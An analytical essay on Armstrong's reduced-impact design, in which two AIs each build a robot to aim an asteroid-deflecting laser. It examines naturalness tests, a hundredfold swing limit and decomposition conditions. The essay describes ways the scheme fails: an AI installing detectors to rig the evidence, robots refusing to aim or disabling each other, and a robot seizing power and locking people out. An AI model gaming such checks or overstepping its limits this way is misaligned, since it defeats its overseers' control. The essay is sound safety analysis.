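Every Z has a rigged twin, which means Z if X is true and not-Z if X is false. "Currently grue" is the twin of "green". If X is true, the twin's log odds are a. If X is false, Z and not-Z change places, so the twin's log odds are −b and its score is Var(a + b). The difference between the two scores is

Var(a + b) − Var(a − b) = 4 Cov(a, b)

The covariance Cov(a, b) is positive if a and b tend to rise and fall together. The measure therefore ranks an ordinary variable above its twin only if evidence that makes Z more likely when X is true also tends to make Z more likely when X is false.

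Suppose X means that it is light, and a sensor is right 90% of the time in the light. Objects are equally likely to be green or blue, and the sensor's accuracy in the dark varies:

| Accuracy in the dark | Cov(a, b) | Score for "green" | Score for "currently grue" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 4.83 | 0 | 19.3 |
| 60% | 0.89 | 3.21 | 6.77 |
| 50% (useless) | 0 | 4.83 | 4.83 |
| 10% (colours swapped) | −4.83 | 19.3 | 0 |

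The test clearly fails in the third row. A sensor that is useless in the dark is ordinary, and human eyes are nearly as bad. But a green reading multiplies the odds of green over blue by nine in the light and leaves them unchanged in the dark, so green and grue get the same score. The sensor in the last row is a grue detector, like the hardness test on Chiron Beta Prime.

The tie breaks if one reading in ten comes from a sensor with its own lamp, which is right 90% of the time even in the dark. Green then scores 4.35 and grue 6.28, which is the right order, but any limit below 4.35 would now reject both.

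Because the designers know what X is, they can write down the twin of any variable. They could drop the limit and require only that a variable score lower than its twin, which means Cov(a, b) must be positive. This would accept green and reject grue in the lamp example. But it would also accept a variable that is rigged only occasionally, such as one that means war on most days and switches with X on Tuesdays.

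### Evidence that depends on Alice

In the asteroid scheme, where X is the event that Alice is on, people who watch the laser fire can learn whether Bob's y-coordinate was right, but only if Alice supplied the right x-coordinate.

This is nearly the same as the sensor that fails in the dark. Suppose Alice is equally likely to be on or off, the y-coordinate is equally likely to be right or wrong, and a random x-coordinate has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being right. If the only evidence is an observatory's hit-or-miss report, which is accurate 90% of the time, "the y-coordinate is right" scores 4.04 and its rigged version scores 4.07.

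A reader of *Presidents, asteroids, natural categories, and reduced impact* found this problem by asking about a different variable, "the robot has written a program with source code S". Its meaning doesn't seem to depend on Alice, whatever S does. Armstrong supposed that S was a superintelligent AI built to start a nuclear war only if Alice was on. A later war would then be evidence that the robot had written S if Alice was on, but not if Alice was off, so the variable would not be natural. The reader replied that whether the asteroid's destruction is evidence about the y-coordinate also depends on whether Alice is on. Armstrong agreed, and said that the laser destroying the asteroid could not be used as a natural category, although "the asteroid hits the Earth" could.

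By the formula, though, "the laser hits the asteroid" scores well, because the observatory's report on a hit is equally reliable whether Alice is on or off. Bob's task, "the y-coordinate is right", scores badly for the same reason that the dangerous program does.

Reading the y-coordinate off the laser's controls would help, because this works whether Alice is on or off. But then the test's result for Bob's task would depend on how often people are expected to check the controls instead of watching the sky, which has nothing to do with whether the task is safe.

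### An AI that changes the evidence

Armstrong himself warned that a deranged person or a powerful AI could deliberately change the evidence by hiding objects in boxes, smashing the clocks and installing detectors for "currently bleen" everywhere. People would then find it easy to learn that an object was currently bleen and hard to learn that it was blue.

If these detectors are right 90% of the time, bleen counts as more natural than blue once they supply more than half of all colour evidence. When they supply 999 readings in every 1,000, bleen scores about 0.019 and blue about 19.3. Bob could have a reason to rig a variable like this if doing so made its robot easier to build. The measure uses the evidence people expect to find, so Bob might only need a firm plan to install the detectors later.

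Armstrong's remedy is to fix the evidence in advance. His example is a random sample of space at the moment both AIs are turned on, which he calls "a theoretical process that the AI cannot affect physically". Nobody has to collect this sample. Bob works out what a probe at a random place would have found at that moment, how likely each finding is, and how each would change the probabilities of X and Z. Any detector that Bob installs later doesn't count, because it wasn't there when the AIs were turned on.

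In *Reduced impact in practice*, Armstrong (2014) had already used an imaginary random sample to estimate an AI's impact. That sample came from the future because the aim was to find out what the AI had changed, whereas the evidence for naturalness has to come from before the AI could change anything.

The drawback is that a sample of the present contains little evidence about later events, which the robot's goals are mostly about. If nothing in the sample bears on Z, then a and b never change, and Z and its rigged twin both score 0. Suppose the findings raise or lower the odds of a war next year by only about 1%, whether or not Alice is on. War then scores 0 and its twin scores about 0.0004, which almost any limit would allow.

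The remedy also undermines Armstrong's answer about the program S. He counted a later nuclear war as evidence that the robot had written S, but a sample taken at switch-on can't include that war. The fixed sample no longer counts against "the y-coordinate is right", but it gives little reason to prefer that variable to its twin.

Another difficulty is that space is mostly empty. If only one probe in a million lands somewhere informative, grue's score falls from 19.3 to about 0.00002. Green still scores lower than grue, but the designers would need a different limit for each way of sampling. The remedy protects the evidence, but Bob still calculates the probabilities, so it doesn't guarantee an honest estimate of what the evidence shows.

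### Familiar words and short definitions

If the designers used Goodman's notion of entrenchment, they would look at how people have used a word instead of at the evidence they themselves expect. *The New Riddle of Induction*, an online essay with the same title as Goodman's chapter on grue, suggests that evolution may have entrenched some concepts too.

Animals that have to tell edible blue berries from poisonous green ones need a sense of colour that doesn't switch at some arbitrary date. One reader objected that this argument is circular, because people had to use induction to learn about evolution.

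The circularity matters less to an engineer, who can take ordinary science for granted. The designers could give Bob a fixed list of established words and let it write the robot's goals using only those. The list would include "war" but not "war if Alice is on, peace if Alice is off", because nobody made predictions about Alice before it existed. Bob couldn't change past usage by installing detectors. But it also couldn't use a good new variable of its own, and the designers would have to stop it from combining ordinary words such as "war" and "switched on" into a rigged variable.

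Judging naturalness by description length would let new variables in. A reader proposed writing green and grue as computer programs, since a program for grue needs a clock as well as a measurement of wavelength and so looks more contrived. The author replied that a programmer who naturally saw in grue would disagree. A programmer who sees in green and one who sees in grue would each write a short program that maps wavelengths to colours and ignores the time. They would learn which of them was wrong only after time t, when one programmer's sensations stopped matching the program's output.

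The length of the shortest program for something does not depend much on the programming language, because a program in one language can include a translator for another. But the translator between green and grue is only about a line long, and the difference in length that is supposed to separate them is just as small, so the choice of language can still change which one has the shorter program.

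One of Armstrong's readers suggested counting how much a concept adds to the length of a description of everything else people know. This is an improvement, because even a language based on grue would need a word for green to describe leaves and emeralds briefly, so green would add nothing. But grue would add nothing either, because it would already be a basic word. An AI that invented its own language could give any rigged variable a short description, so the designers would have to choose the language.

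### Natural properties

The philosopher David Lewis met the same problem when he tried to define laws of nature as the simplest and most informative summary of the facts. Sider (2024) explains in *Crash Course on Naturalness* that any theory can be reduced to the single axiom "everything is F" if F is a new word that applies only in worlds where the theory is true. Lewis therefore required the summary to use only words for perfectly natural properties, such as charge and mass. He thought the world determines which properties these are, whatever language people speak.

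Other properties are more natural the more briefly they can be defined in terms of the perfectly natural ones. On this view, green is more natural than grue. A definition of green in terms of physics would be long, but a definition of grue would be longer, because it would have to cover green, blue and the time.

It would be hard to turn this into a limit. Suppose that in basic physical terms "nuclear war" takes 10,000 symbols to define, "Alice is on" takes 1,000 and "financial crisis" takes 50,000. The rigged twin of "nuclear war" needs the first two definitions, so it takes about 11,000 symbols, and any limit that allowed "financial crisis" would also allow the twin. Comparing each variable with its own twin would avoid this problem, but nobody can write a definition of war in terms of charge and mass, and people couldn't check one that Bob wrote.

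People might also start from the wrong list of basic properties. Looking for a smallest set of properties that settles everything else would not prevent this, as Sider's example of "schmass" shows. An object's schmass equals its mass if it has unit negative charge and twice its mass otherwise. A list with schmass in place of mass settles just as much and is just as short. Defenders of natural properties reply that successful science is good, though fallible, evidence about which properties are natural. In practice this would mean giving Bob the vocabulary of current physics, which comes close to Goodman's entrenchment again.

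Franklin-Hall's *Natural Kinds as Categorical Bottlenecks* takes a position between the two. It holds that natural kinds are the categories that would serve people and a wide range of agents with other aims and abilities. Grue would do badly by this standard, because the inhabitants of Chiron Beta Prime have a use for it but people on Earth don't. Knowing whether a stone reflects both blue and green light would be useful on either planet.

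### Natural latents

There is now a mathematical theory of when different agents can share a concept. It concerns latents, which are variables that an agent doesn't observe directly but uses to explain its observations. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, call a latent Λ natural over two observations, O₁ and O₂, if it meets two conditions:

- Mediation: P(O₁, O₂|Λ) = P(O₁|Λ) × P(O₂|Λ). To someone who knows Λ, one observation gives no further information about the other.
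- Redundancy: Λ = f₁(O₁) = f₂(O₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂. Either observation alone is enough to work out Λ.

One of the paper's examples is the temperature of a gas that has reached equilibrium in a closed container. Any reasonably large portion of the gas is enough to determine the temperature, and two portions far apart have almost nothing else in common.

Suppose a second agent makes the same predictions about O₁ and O₂, and has a latent that fully explains the connection between them. Wentworth and Lorell prove that the first agent's latent, if it is natural, can be worked out from the second agent's, because anything that can be learned from each observation separately can also be learned from whatever explains their connection. They also prove that no other kind of latent has this guarantee, since the second agent could use O₁ or O₂ as its latent. In the asteroid scheme, this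 would mean that people could translate the concepts in the robot's goals into their own.

To apply this to grue, suppose we have two photographs of different parts of a leaf that is either green or blue. Day and night are equally likely, and neither photograph shows which it is. Green is natural, because either photograph reveals the colour and the two have nothing else in common. "Currently grue" fails, because neither photograph shows whether the leaf is currently grue, so one bit of uncertainty remains.

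The result changes if each photograph also shows a clock, because the photographs then have both the colour and the time in common. Colour and time together form a natural latent, but so do grueness and time, because each pair can be worked out from the other. Neither green nor grue is natural on its own, and they fall short by the same amount. The theory identifies the shared information but gives no reason to put green in a goal instead of grue.

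Alice's state could play the same role as the clock. If two observations both reveal whether Alice is on, "war if Alice is on, peace if Alice is off" passes the naturalness test as well as "war" does. The designers would have to choose observations that don't reveal Alice's state, and this choice would matter as much as the choice of evidence does in Armstrong's measure. Wentworth and Lorell assume the two agents already agree on how to divide the world into observations.

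Noise is also a problem here. *Natural Latents* has an approximate version of the theorem, which allows each condition a small error in bits. According to *Two classical answers to what do two variables share*, a post from June 2026, replacing one of two identical bits with a random one 1% of the time rules out an exact natural latent, although the two still share 0.955 bits of information. Two sensors that disagree one time in ten share 0.531 bits, but a variable that fully explains their agreement must carry at least 0.873 bits.

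A follow-up post, *Approximate natural latents have exact prices*, gives a rule for converting such figures into errors. For these two sensors, any variable that fully explains their agreement must have redundancy errors totalling at least 0.873 − 0.531 = 0.342 bits. The designers would therefore still have to decide how much error to allow, as they do with Armstrong's limit.

### From one case to the other

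A variable that is natural with Alice off must also be natural with Alice on. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* shows how badly this can fail. One agent is almost sure that a channel copies a million-bit message exactly, and another is almost sure that the channel's output is independent of its input. Each gives the other's view a probability of about one in 2⁵⁰. The first agent's natural latent is the whole message and the second agent's is empty, yet 50 bits of evidence would be enough to switch either agent to the other's view. A robot that assumes Alice is off might get about that much evidence from meeting Alice's robot.

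*A Robust Natural Latent Over A Mixed Distribution* gives an encouraging result about a weighted mixture of several models of the world. If a latent is approximately natural over the mixture, and small changes to the weights don't affect its error, then it is approximately natural in each model separately. Here, the models would be the world with Alice on and the world with Alice off.

The guarantee is weak if one of the weights is tiny, because the error in a model can be as large as the mixture's error divided by that model's weight. If the model with Alice off has a weight of one in a million, an error of 0.001 bits in the mixture allows an error of up to 1,000 bits in that model. With equal weights the limit is only 0.002 bits, so the designers should use equal weights even though Alice is almost certainly on.

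The paper should also test variables on the mixture of the worlds where Alice is on and off, instead of on each world separately. The variable "war if Alice is on, peace if Alice is off" just means war in the first world and peace in the second, so it would pass the test in each. It would fail only when the observations come from the mixture and don't reveal which world they belong to.

### What could replace the measure?

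Mediation seems too strict for the asteroid scheme. Two newspapers share the weather and the football results as well as any news of a war, so "war" alone never explains everything they have in common. Redundancy alone looks more promising. Under that test, Bob could use a variable only if people could work it out, with little error, from each of several separate observations that don't reveal whether Alice is on.

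This handles one case that the variance could not. If war has a probability of one in a million and Alice is equally likely to be on or off, the variable "war if Alice is on, peace if Alice is off" is about as uncertain as a coin toss to anyone who doesn't know Alice's state. The variable therefore fails the test by about one bit, however rare war is.

The redundancy test would exclude any variable that leaves only one trace. If the laser's control panel is the only reliable record of the y-coordinate, Bob's own task would fail the test. The test also fails to exclude a variable that switches between two rare events, such as "war if Alice is on, plague if Alice is off". If each event has a probability of one in a million, the variable is almost certainly false whether or not Alice is on, so its error is only about 0.00002 bits. Armstrong's variance would not exclude it either.

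A fixed list of established words would exclude that variable, provided that Bob couldn't combine the words into new ones. Such a list is probably the safest replacement for a first attempt, with the redundancy test kept for variables that Bob invents. But it would give up much of what Armstrong wanted, which was a test that doesn't require people to specify in advance which variables are natural.

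## How much may a permitted variable depend on the other AI?

A natural variable, such as "the laser hits the asteroid", can still depend heavily on whether Alice is on. This wouldn't matter if Bob could build a robot that behaved well for all values of its permitted variables. In *Presidents, asteroids, natural categories, and reduced impact*, Armstrong doubts that anyone could, because nobody can consider every strange case. A more realistic robot is safe in expectation, meaning that it may fail for some odd combinations of values, but these almost never occur.

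These combinations almost never occur in the calibration case, where Alice is off, because Bob's goal counts only that case. They could be common in the deployment case, where Alice is on.

The president example shows how this could go wrong. Suppose an AI runs security at the president's office, and its programmers know only that it behaves well if the president dies. The vice president then almost always takes over, so the AI treats this as certain and locks everybody else out of the office. If the president dies, this rule causes trouble perhaps one time in 1,000, when somebody else takes over. If the president lives, the AI locks the president out. "The vice president holds the office" is an ordinary variable that nobody has rigged, but it is almost always true if the president dies and false if the president lives.

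### The hundredfold limit

Armstrong's remedy is to limit the probability swing of the permitted variables. Let z be one complete list of values for Z1, Z2 and the rest. For every possible list, the design requires

1/100 ≤ P(z|X) / P(z|¬X) ≤ 100

He offered 100 only as an example. To see what the limit achieves, let F be the set of lists in which the robot fails, and let ε be the total probability of F with Alice off. With Alice on, each list is at most 100 times as likely. Adding up over the lists in F gives

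P(F|X) = Σ P(z|X) ≤ Σ 100 × P(z|¬X) = 100ε

A robot that fails one time in a million with Alice off therefore fails at most one time in ten thousand with Alice on. The same argument applies to expected harm if each list has a fixed amount of harm.

This proof uses only the upper limit. The lower limit makes the guarantee also hold from X to ¬X, so the designers can calibrate on either case.

The guarantee is useful only if ε is very small. A robot that fails 1% of the time with Alice off could fail about 99% of the time with Alice on. Establishing a small ε by testing alone would be slow, because showing with 95% confidence that a failure rate is below one in a million takes about three million trials without a failure.

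The proof also assumes that the values of the permitted variables determine whether the robot fails, or at least how likely it is to fail. Suppose that for some common list of values, the robot never fails with Alice off but fails half the time if it bumps into Alice's robot. Even if that list were equally likely whether Alice is on or off, the failure rate would still rise from zero. The limit protects against unusual values of the permitted variables, but not against failures with other causes.

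Limiting each variable separately would not be enough. Three independent signs could each be 99 times as likely with Alice on, which is just inside the limit. As in the president example, all three together would then be about 970,000 times as likely, and a robot that failed only when it saw all three would fail that many times as often.

The ratio is also the factor by which learning the values z changes the odds that Alice is on, which explains why Armstrong applies it to whole lists. Under the limit, someone who starts by thinking that Alice is equally likely to be on or off, and then learns the value of every permitted variable, can become at most about 99% sure that Alice is on.

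### Which variables pass?

Armstrong assumes that a correct shot cuts the risk of an asteroid strike about tenfold. Say the risk is 0.9 without a correct shot and 0.09 with one. The other probabilities in this table are also invented:

| Variable | Probability with Alice off | Probability with Alice on | Ratio if true | Ratio if false | Passes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The asteroid hits the Earth | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.1 | 9.1 | Yes |
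| The laser hits the asteroid | 0.001 | 0.99 | 990 | 0.01 | No |
| A second robot is walking about | One in a billion | 0.95 | 950 million | 0.05 | No |
| War if Alice is on, peace if Alice is off | 0.999999 | 0.000001 | About one-millionth | About a million | No |
| War if Alice is on, plague if Alice is off | 0.000001 | 0.000001 | 1 | 1 | Yes |

The limit rules out "a second robot is walking about" by a huge margin, which is useful because a variable like that would let Bob's robot treat the two cases differently. It also rules out the variable that switches between war and peace, which can get a very good naturalness score because war is so rare. But a variable that switches between two equally rare disasters shows no dependence on the other AI by this measure, so the limit allows it.

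The asteroid variable passes the test only because the asteroid might have missed the Earth anyway. Suppose the risk of a strike is 99.5% without a correct shot and 9.95% with one. The laser still cuts the risk tenfold, but the Earth's chance of survival rises from 0.5% to about 90%, a ratio of 180. With a tenfold cut, the variable fails whenever the risk without a correct shot is above about 99.1%. It would also fail in the earlier version of the example, where Bob's correct coordinate gave the Earth a one in 1,000 chance of survival with Alice off and certain survival with Alice on.

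If the variable "the asteroid hits the Earth" isn't permitted, neither is any variable that reveals whether the Earth survived, such as whether the Shanghai stock exchange opens next month. Bob would then have very few variables left for telling its robot to be careful, so the design would be least usable when the danger is most certain.

### Blends that hide something worse

A variable could also pass a test by mixing an unacceptable part with an acceptable one. Armstrong has a no-decomposition condition for both the naturalness test and the swing test. He thought the dangerous way for the scheme to fail would be for these conditions to fail, because the robot's restraint might then not carry over.

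A variable could mean "green" on 99 days in 100 and "currently grue" on the remaining day. If the evidence comes from the colour sensor that is right 90% of the time, and its readings don't show what day it is, this blend has a naturalness score of only about 0.007. "Green" itself scored 0.019 when an occasional odd witness reported on grueness, so a limit on the score would probably permit the blend.

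Armstrong's condition rejects a variable Z if some other variable Y has a lower score and agrees with Z either whenever X is true or whenever X is false. When X is true, "green" and "currently grue" mean the same thing, so the blend always agrees with "green". "Green" scores 0 with this sensor, so the condition rejects the blend. It also rejects the variable that switches between war and plague, because that variable agrees with "war" when Alice is on, and "war" has a lower score as long as the evidence about war is equally good whether Alice is on or off.

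Armstrong was not certain that his definition caught what he wanted the condition to catch, and with good reason, because it can also reject ordinary variables. The sensor that gave "green" a score of 3.21 is right 90% of the time in the light and 60% in the dark. Suppose a printer copies each of its readings onto a slip of paper, with a 10% chance of printing the wrong colour, and nobody reads the slips. Let Y mean "the object is green" in the light and "green is printed on the slip" in the dark.

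In the light, a green reading multiplies the odds of Y by nine, because the sensor is right 90% of the time. In the dark, it also makes the odds of Y nine to one, because the printer copies correctly 90% of the time. A blue reading has the opposite effect in both cases. Y therefore scores 0, and it agrees with "green" whenever it is light. Because of Y, "green" fails the condition, while Y passes, though its meaning switches from the colour of an object to the colour on a slip. Designers could avoid this by comparing Z only with variables from an approved list, which they would have to write.

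Under the swing condition, a permitted variable must not break down into natural parts that swing more than it does. One example is the variable "it is raining in Paris or a second robot is walking about", where the chance of rain is 0.3. Its probability is 0.3 with Alice off and 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.95 = 0.965 with Alice on. The ratios are 3.2 if the variable is true and 0.05 if it is false, so it passes the hundredfold limit. But on a dry day it is true only if there is a second robot, so a goal written in terms of it could make Bob's robot react to Alice's. The part about the second robot has a ratio of 950 million, so the condition rules out the combined variable.

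Armstrong does not define what counts as a part of a variable, and whether "the asteroid hits the Earth" meets the condition depends on the definition. Whether the asteroid strikes depends partly on whether the laser hits it, and "the laser hits the asteroid" is a natural variable with a ratio of 990. If the parts of a variable include whatever determines it, "the asteroid hits the Earth" fails, and the scheme loses its most important variable. If the parts are only the pieces that its definition mentions, the asteroid variable passes. But the blend of rain and robots would then pass too if Bob had a single basic word for it, just as "grue" looks simple to somebody who grew up with the word.

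### Is a hundredfold increase safe?

A commenter on *Presidents, asteroids, natural categories, and reduced impact* objects that a hundredfold increase is "not safe for things like nuclear war". This is right. If the chance of a nuclear war in the next few years is 0.1% with Alice off, the limit would allow it to be 10% with Alice on. If it is 1% with Alice off, the limit would allow about 99%.

The limit applies to ratios, regardless of how bad an event is. A hundredfold increase in the chance that a small meteorite dents somebody's car would hardly matter. Designers could set a stricter limit for wars than for dents, but they would then need a list of the events to worry about, which reduced impact was supposed to make unnecessary.

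An edit to the same comment suggests a repair, which is to lower the limit from 100 to about 2. The asteroid's own ratios, 0.1 and 9.1, would break this limit, so its fate has to be an exception. The repair borrows the device of a later announcement from Armstrong and Levinstein. Let A be the event that, a week later, somebody announces that the asteroid missed. The design then requires

1/2 ≤ P(z|X, A) / P(z|¬X, A) ≤ 2

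The asteroid now misses on both sides of the comparison. With Alice on, the laser probably caused the miss, and with Alice off it was luck. Saving the Earth therefore no longer counts as a swing, but making a nuclear war three times as likely does.

The overall guarantee is weaker than a factor of 2. If the announcement is always accurate, A has a probability of 0.1 with Alice off and 0.91 with Alice on, which makes it 9.1 times as likely. A list of values that occurs only after the announcement can therefore become up to 2 × 9.1 = 18.2 times as likely. A war with a probability of one in a million with Alice off could have a probability of about 18 in a million with Alice on, compared with 100 in a million under the original limit. Some of this increase would be innocent, because countries can go to war only if an asteroid hasn't destroyed them.

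The formula also doesn't cover worlds without the announcement, which make up 9% of the worlds with Alice on. Designers could cover them by applying the same limit to P(z|X, ¬A) / P(z|¬X, ¬A). The overall factor would still be at most 18.2, because the lack of an announcement is less likely with Alice on.

Another comment in the discussion reads "Possibly… This might be the fatal flaw...", and a further one says only that the matter is interesting and needs more thought. The "fatal flaw" could be the hundredfold limit, or the question of whether the asteroid's destruction is evidence about the y-coordinate only if Alice is on. The repair largely fixes the first problem but doesn't help with the second.

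### Too many variables

The limit on whole lists becomes harder to meet as the number of variables grows. Suppose each variable is true with probability 0.5 if Alice is off and 0.55 if Alice is on, independently of the others. Each is 1.1 times as likely to be true with Alice on. But with 49 such variables, the list in which all are true has a ratio of 1.1⁴⁹, or about 107, which is over the limit. The list in which all are false breaks the lower limit at 44 variables, since 0.9⁴⁴ is slightly less than 1/100. Eight variables are enough to break an upper limit of 2.

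This conflicts with the coarse-graining that Armstrong and Levinstein use to measure impact, which needs millions or billions of varied variables so that an AI can't gain power without disturbing some of them. With a billion independent variables, the ratio for each would have to stay within about five parts in a billion of 1. The permitted variables don't have to be the ones in the coarse-graining, but Bob can use only permitted variables to tell its robot to have a reduced impact, and a robot whose goals mention only 40 variables has no reason to be careful with anything else.

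The conflict is less severe if the variables are not independent. Suppose Alice affects the variables only through the asteroid's fate, s, which is either a strike or a miss. Then

P(z|X) = Σ P(z|s) × P(s|X) ≤ Σ P(z|s) × 9.1 × P(s|¬X) = 9.1 × P(z|¬X)

where the sums run over the two possible fates. In the same way, the ratio can't fall below 0.1. This holds for any number of variables, so a strike could change the Shanghai stock exchange, the air pressure in Dhaka and a billion other things without breaking the limit of 100.

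Alice's other effects cause the problem. Its robot might delay some traffic, use some electricity and appear in a few news reports. The limit excludes any single variable that reveals Alice, but many weak traces together could exceed it.

Designers could also relax the limit slightly, by allowing a few unlikely lists to break it. If B is the set of lists with a ratio above 100, the proof becomes

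P(F|X) ≤ 100ε + P(B|X)

With the 49 variables, B contains only the list in which all of them are true. The probability of that list when Alice is on is 0.55⁴⁹, or about two in ten trillion, so breaking the limit does almost no harm. But with 1,000 equally sensitive variables, B has a probability of more than half, and the guarantee is worthless.

But the relaxed version allows far more variables if each depends on Alice only very slightly. With a billion independent variables, each could be three parts in 100,000 more likely to be true with Alice on, and P(B|X) would be only about six in a million. This limit on each variable is thousands of times looser than the strict one. Some variables might meet it easily, because unpredictable effects, such as a passing robot's influence on next month's weather, barely change the probabilities. Traffic delays and news reports near the laser are much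 easier to predict, so Bob would probably have to leave many of them out.

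## Would the finished design aim the laser safely?

Armstrong's *Presidents, asteroids, natural categories, and reduced impact* combines the tests into a complete design and tries it on a harder version of the asteroid problem. Each AI now writes the goals of a robot instead of outputting coordinates. The robot moves around for a while, deals with whatever it meets, and then aims the laser.

Bob's instructions have four parts:

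1. Bob wants the laser to have the correct y-coordinate.
2. If Alice is off, Bob strongly wants to have a reduced impact.
3. Bob must write its robot's utility function in permitted variables, which have to pass the naturalness and swing tests and meet the no-decomposition conditions.
4. The evidence for the naturalness test is a random sample of space at the moment both AIs come on, so Bob can't tamper with it.

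Alice has the same instructions for the x-coordinate.

### Running the design

With Alice off, a correct y-coordinate would change very little, so Bob wants a robot that sets the coordinate and changes little else. Bob might give the robot one point for the right coordinate and subtract points for wars, market crashes and other large changes, as long as it describes all of these in permitted variables.

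The robot goes out and soon meets Alice's robot, because Alice is almost certainly on. In the earlier version with moving robots, Bob had to act as if Alice were off, so it had to find another explanation for what it saw. The new robot can believe what it sees, but the swing limit keeps "a second robot is moving around" out of its utility function. Armstrong concludes that the robot will have no motive to change its behaviour just because it sees the other one.

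Both robots then reach the laser. One sets the x-coordinate, the other sets the y-coordinate, and the laser fires. The tenfold cut in the risk of a strike is well within the hundredfold limit. Armstrong takes this to mean that the robots' general low-impact goal will remain in force, so both will aim correctly and do nothing else important.

The design is weakest when the two robots meet. A utility function determines a robot's goals, but the robot can still use everything it observes to predict the variables in that function. Some uses of this information are harmless, such as walking around the other robot. But the robot also learns from the meeting that the laser will have the right x-coordinate, so its own coordinate will probably decide whether the asteroid hits the Earth. If its goals depend in any way on what happens to the asteroid, it may now behave differently.

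### Slider's objection

A commenter called Slider found a contradiction in the original post. Armstrong had written that if Alice was off, Bob would want low impact so strongly that it would not want the correct y-coordinate, but a few lines later he described Bob building a robot that would set the correct y-coordinate in that case.

One reply was that the robot would aim wrongly if Alice were off, but that Alice was almost certainly on. Slider answered that Bob plans for the case where Alice is off and has to build a robot that ignores whether Alice is on. If Bob's plan is not to aim, the robot won't aim in either case.

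Armstrong then explained that a correct y-coordinate has little impact with Alice off, and that Bob separately wants it, so Bob will have it set. The construction is meant to preserve both wishes when Alice is on, although he admitted that they conflict there. Slider pointed out that in this explanation Bob uses his wish to aim to choose between two low-impact options, whereas in the post his wish to do nothing takes priority.

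Armstrong agreed that he had made a mistake. He had meant that Bob would not want the correct y-coordinate if the correct x-coordinate were also there. That seemed too complicated to put in the post, so he deleted the sentence. He also noted at the top that the post was unclear and needed redoing.

The deletion makes Bob's instructions consistent, but Slider had also objected to the robot's reasoning. The robot has to reason the same way whether Alice is on or off, so it can't treat aiming as low-impact because Alice is off. Armstrong's longer sentence describes exactly this problem. In the real case the correct x-coordinate is there, so a robot that shared Bob's wish, as he had meant to describe it, would not aim.

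### Carrying over "do not aim"

Armstrong and Levinstein raise the same worry, that the subagent might extend low impact to include "not outputting the correct y-coordinates". Whether it does depends on how Bob writes the robot's goals.

Suppose Bob gives the robot a penalty like Bob's own. The robot gets 1 for the right y-coordinate and loses 100 times the change it makes to the chance of a strike. It measures that change against what would happen if it didn't exist and the y-coordinate were random. As before, the chance of a strike is 0.9 without a correct shot and 0.09 with one, and a random coordinate is right one time in 1,000.

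| Robot's choice | Chance of a strike, Alice off | Score, Alice off | Chance of a strike, Alice on | Score, Alice on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random y-coordinate | 0.9 | 0.001 | 0.899 | 0.001 |
| Correct y-coordinate | 0.899 | 0.92 | 0.09 | About −80 |

This robot aims the laser correctly when its aim makes almost no difference, but refuses when aiming correctly could save the Earth. It would refuse even without seeing Alice's robot if it estimated more than about a 1.1% chance that Alice's robot was on.

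The swing limit doesn't prevent this, because it restricts which variables Bob may use but doesn't set how much change the robot should accept. A fall in the chance of impact from 0.9 to 0.09 is only tenfold, so "the asteroid hits the Earth" is a permitted variable, but the robot still counts the fall as a change of 81 percentage points. Bob could tell the robot to accept any change smaller than a hundredfold. The robot would then aim the laser, but it would also accept a tenfold increase in the chance of nuclear war.

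Bob's robot has a third choice: it can set the correct y-coordinate and stop Alice's robot from setting the x-coordinate. The chance of a strike then stays at 0.899, as if Bob's robot had never existed, so the penalty is zero. Bob's robot still gets its full point, which gives it a score of 1, the highest possible. Its goals don't protect Alice's robot, because the swing limit has excluded any variable that would reveal the presence of Alice's robot. Alice's robot has the same reason to stop Bob's, so the two could fight over the laser.

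A reader of *high impact from low impact* imagined a more extreme version, in which an AI kills everybody so that nobody can trick it into having a large impact again. A working penalty should prevent that, but it might not prevent the robot from disabling one machine.

### Making an exception for the asteroid

Armstrong and Levinstein suggest two ways to stop the robot from carrying over "do not aim". One is to require the robot's concepts to be roughly independent of whether the other AI is on. The hundredfold limit is too loose for this, since it permits the asteroid variable. A much stricter limit would exclude that variable, but it would also exclude most other useful variables, because an asteroid strike would affect the markets, the weather and almost everything else people care about.

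The other suggestion is to make an exception for a successful deflection, using the kind of announcement that Armstrong and Levinstein used for stock tips. The robot would compare the worlds with and without itself only in cases where somebody later announces that the asteroid missed. The Earth survives in both worlds, so aiming correctly no longer counts as a large change, and the robot gains nothing by stopping Alice's. The asteroid has a 10% chance of missing without a correct shot, so the comparison doesn't depend on a very strange world.

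This remedy is more promising, but the exception has to be in the robot's own goals. The commenter's repair to the swing limit uses a similar announcement only to decide which variables Bob may use, so a robot could pass the repaired test and still refuse to aim.

Another problem is that the design requires a utility function, and an impact penalty isn't one. Bob could instead assign fixed losses to particular disasters, such as a war or a robot takeover, and leave out the asteroid. The robot would then aim the laser, but it would be careful only about the disasters Bob had listed.

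### Does Bob care what happens if Alice is on?

Even if a suitable robot is possible, Bob needs a reason to build it. In Armstrong and Levinstein's version, each AI is indifferent or nearly indifferent to what happens if the other is on. In the four-part design, the goal of low impact applies only if Alice is off, but the goal of a correct coordinate applies whether she is on or off.

If Bob wants the correct coordinate in both cases, it has a good reason to build a robot that aims when Alice is on, but it also has a reason to make the robot ruthless in that case. Suppose a careful robot succeeds 95% of the time. Another robot is just as careful if Alice is off, but if Alice is on, it seizes the power supply, locks everybody out of the building, and then succeeds 99.9% of the time. Alice is almost certainly on, so the second robot is worth nearly 0.05 more to Bob. The penalty doesn't offset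 this gain, because it covers only what the robot would do with Alice off.

If Bob cares about the coordinate only when Alice is off, it has no reason to build the ruthless robot. But it also has no reason to prefer a robot that aims when Alice is on over one that refuses. The designers could try telling Bob to value the correct coordinate in both cases, but only if the robot is equally careful in both. They would then need to define equal care, and the permitted variables were supposed to provide that definition.

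### Three ways to fail

Armstrong lists three ways the approach could fail, two of which he calls graceful:

- Bob can't build a reduced-impact robot with the permitted variables, so it does nothing.
- Bob evades the attempt to give it a larger impact and remains a reduced-impact AI that does little.
- A no-decomposition condition fails, so the robot's restraint may not carry over to the real case and its behaviour becomes undefined.

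He describes the second outcome as "not ideal, but not deadly". This is true of the AI's own effects, but the asteroid would still be approaching. The laser needs both coordinates, so one graceful failure would make it miss. If each AI independently had a 70% chance of producing a robot that aimed correctly, the laser would have both coordinates only 49% of the time.

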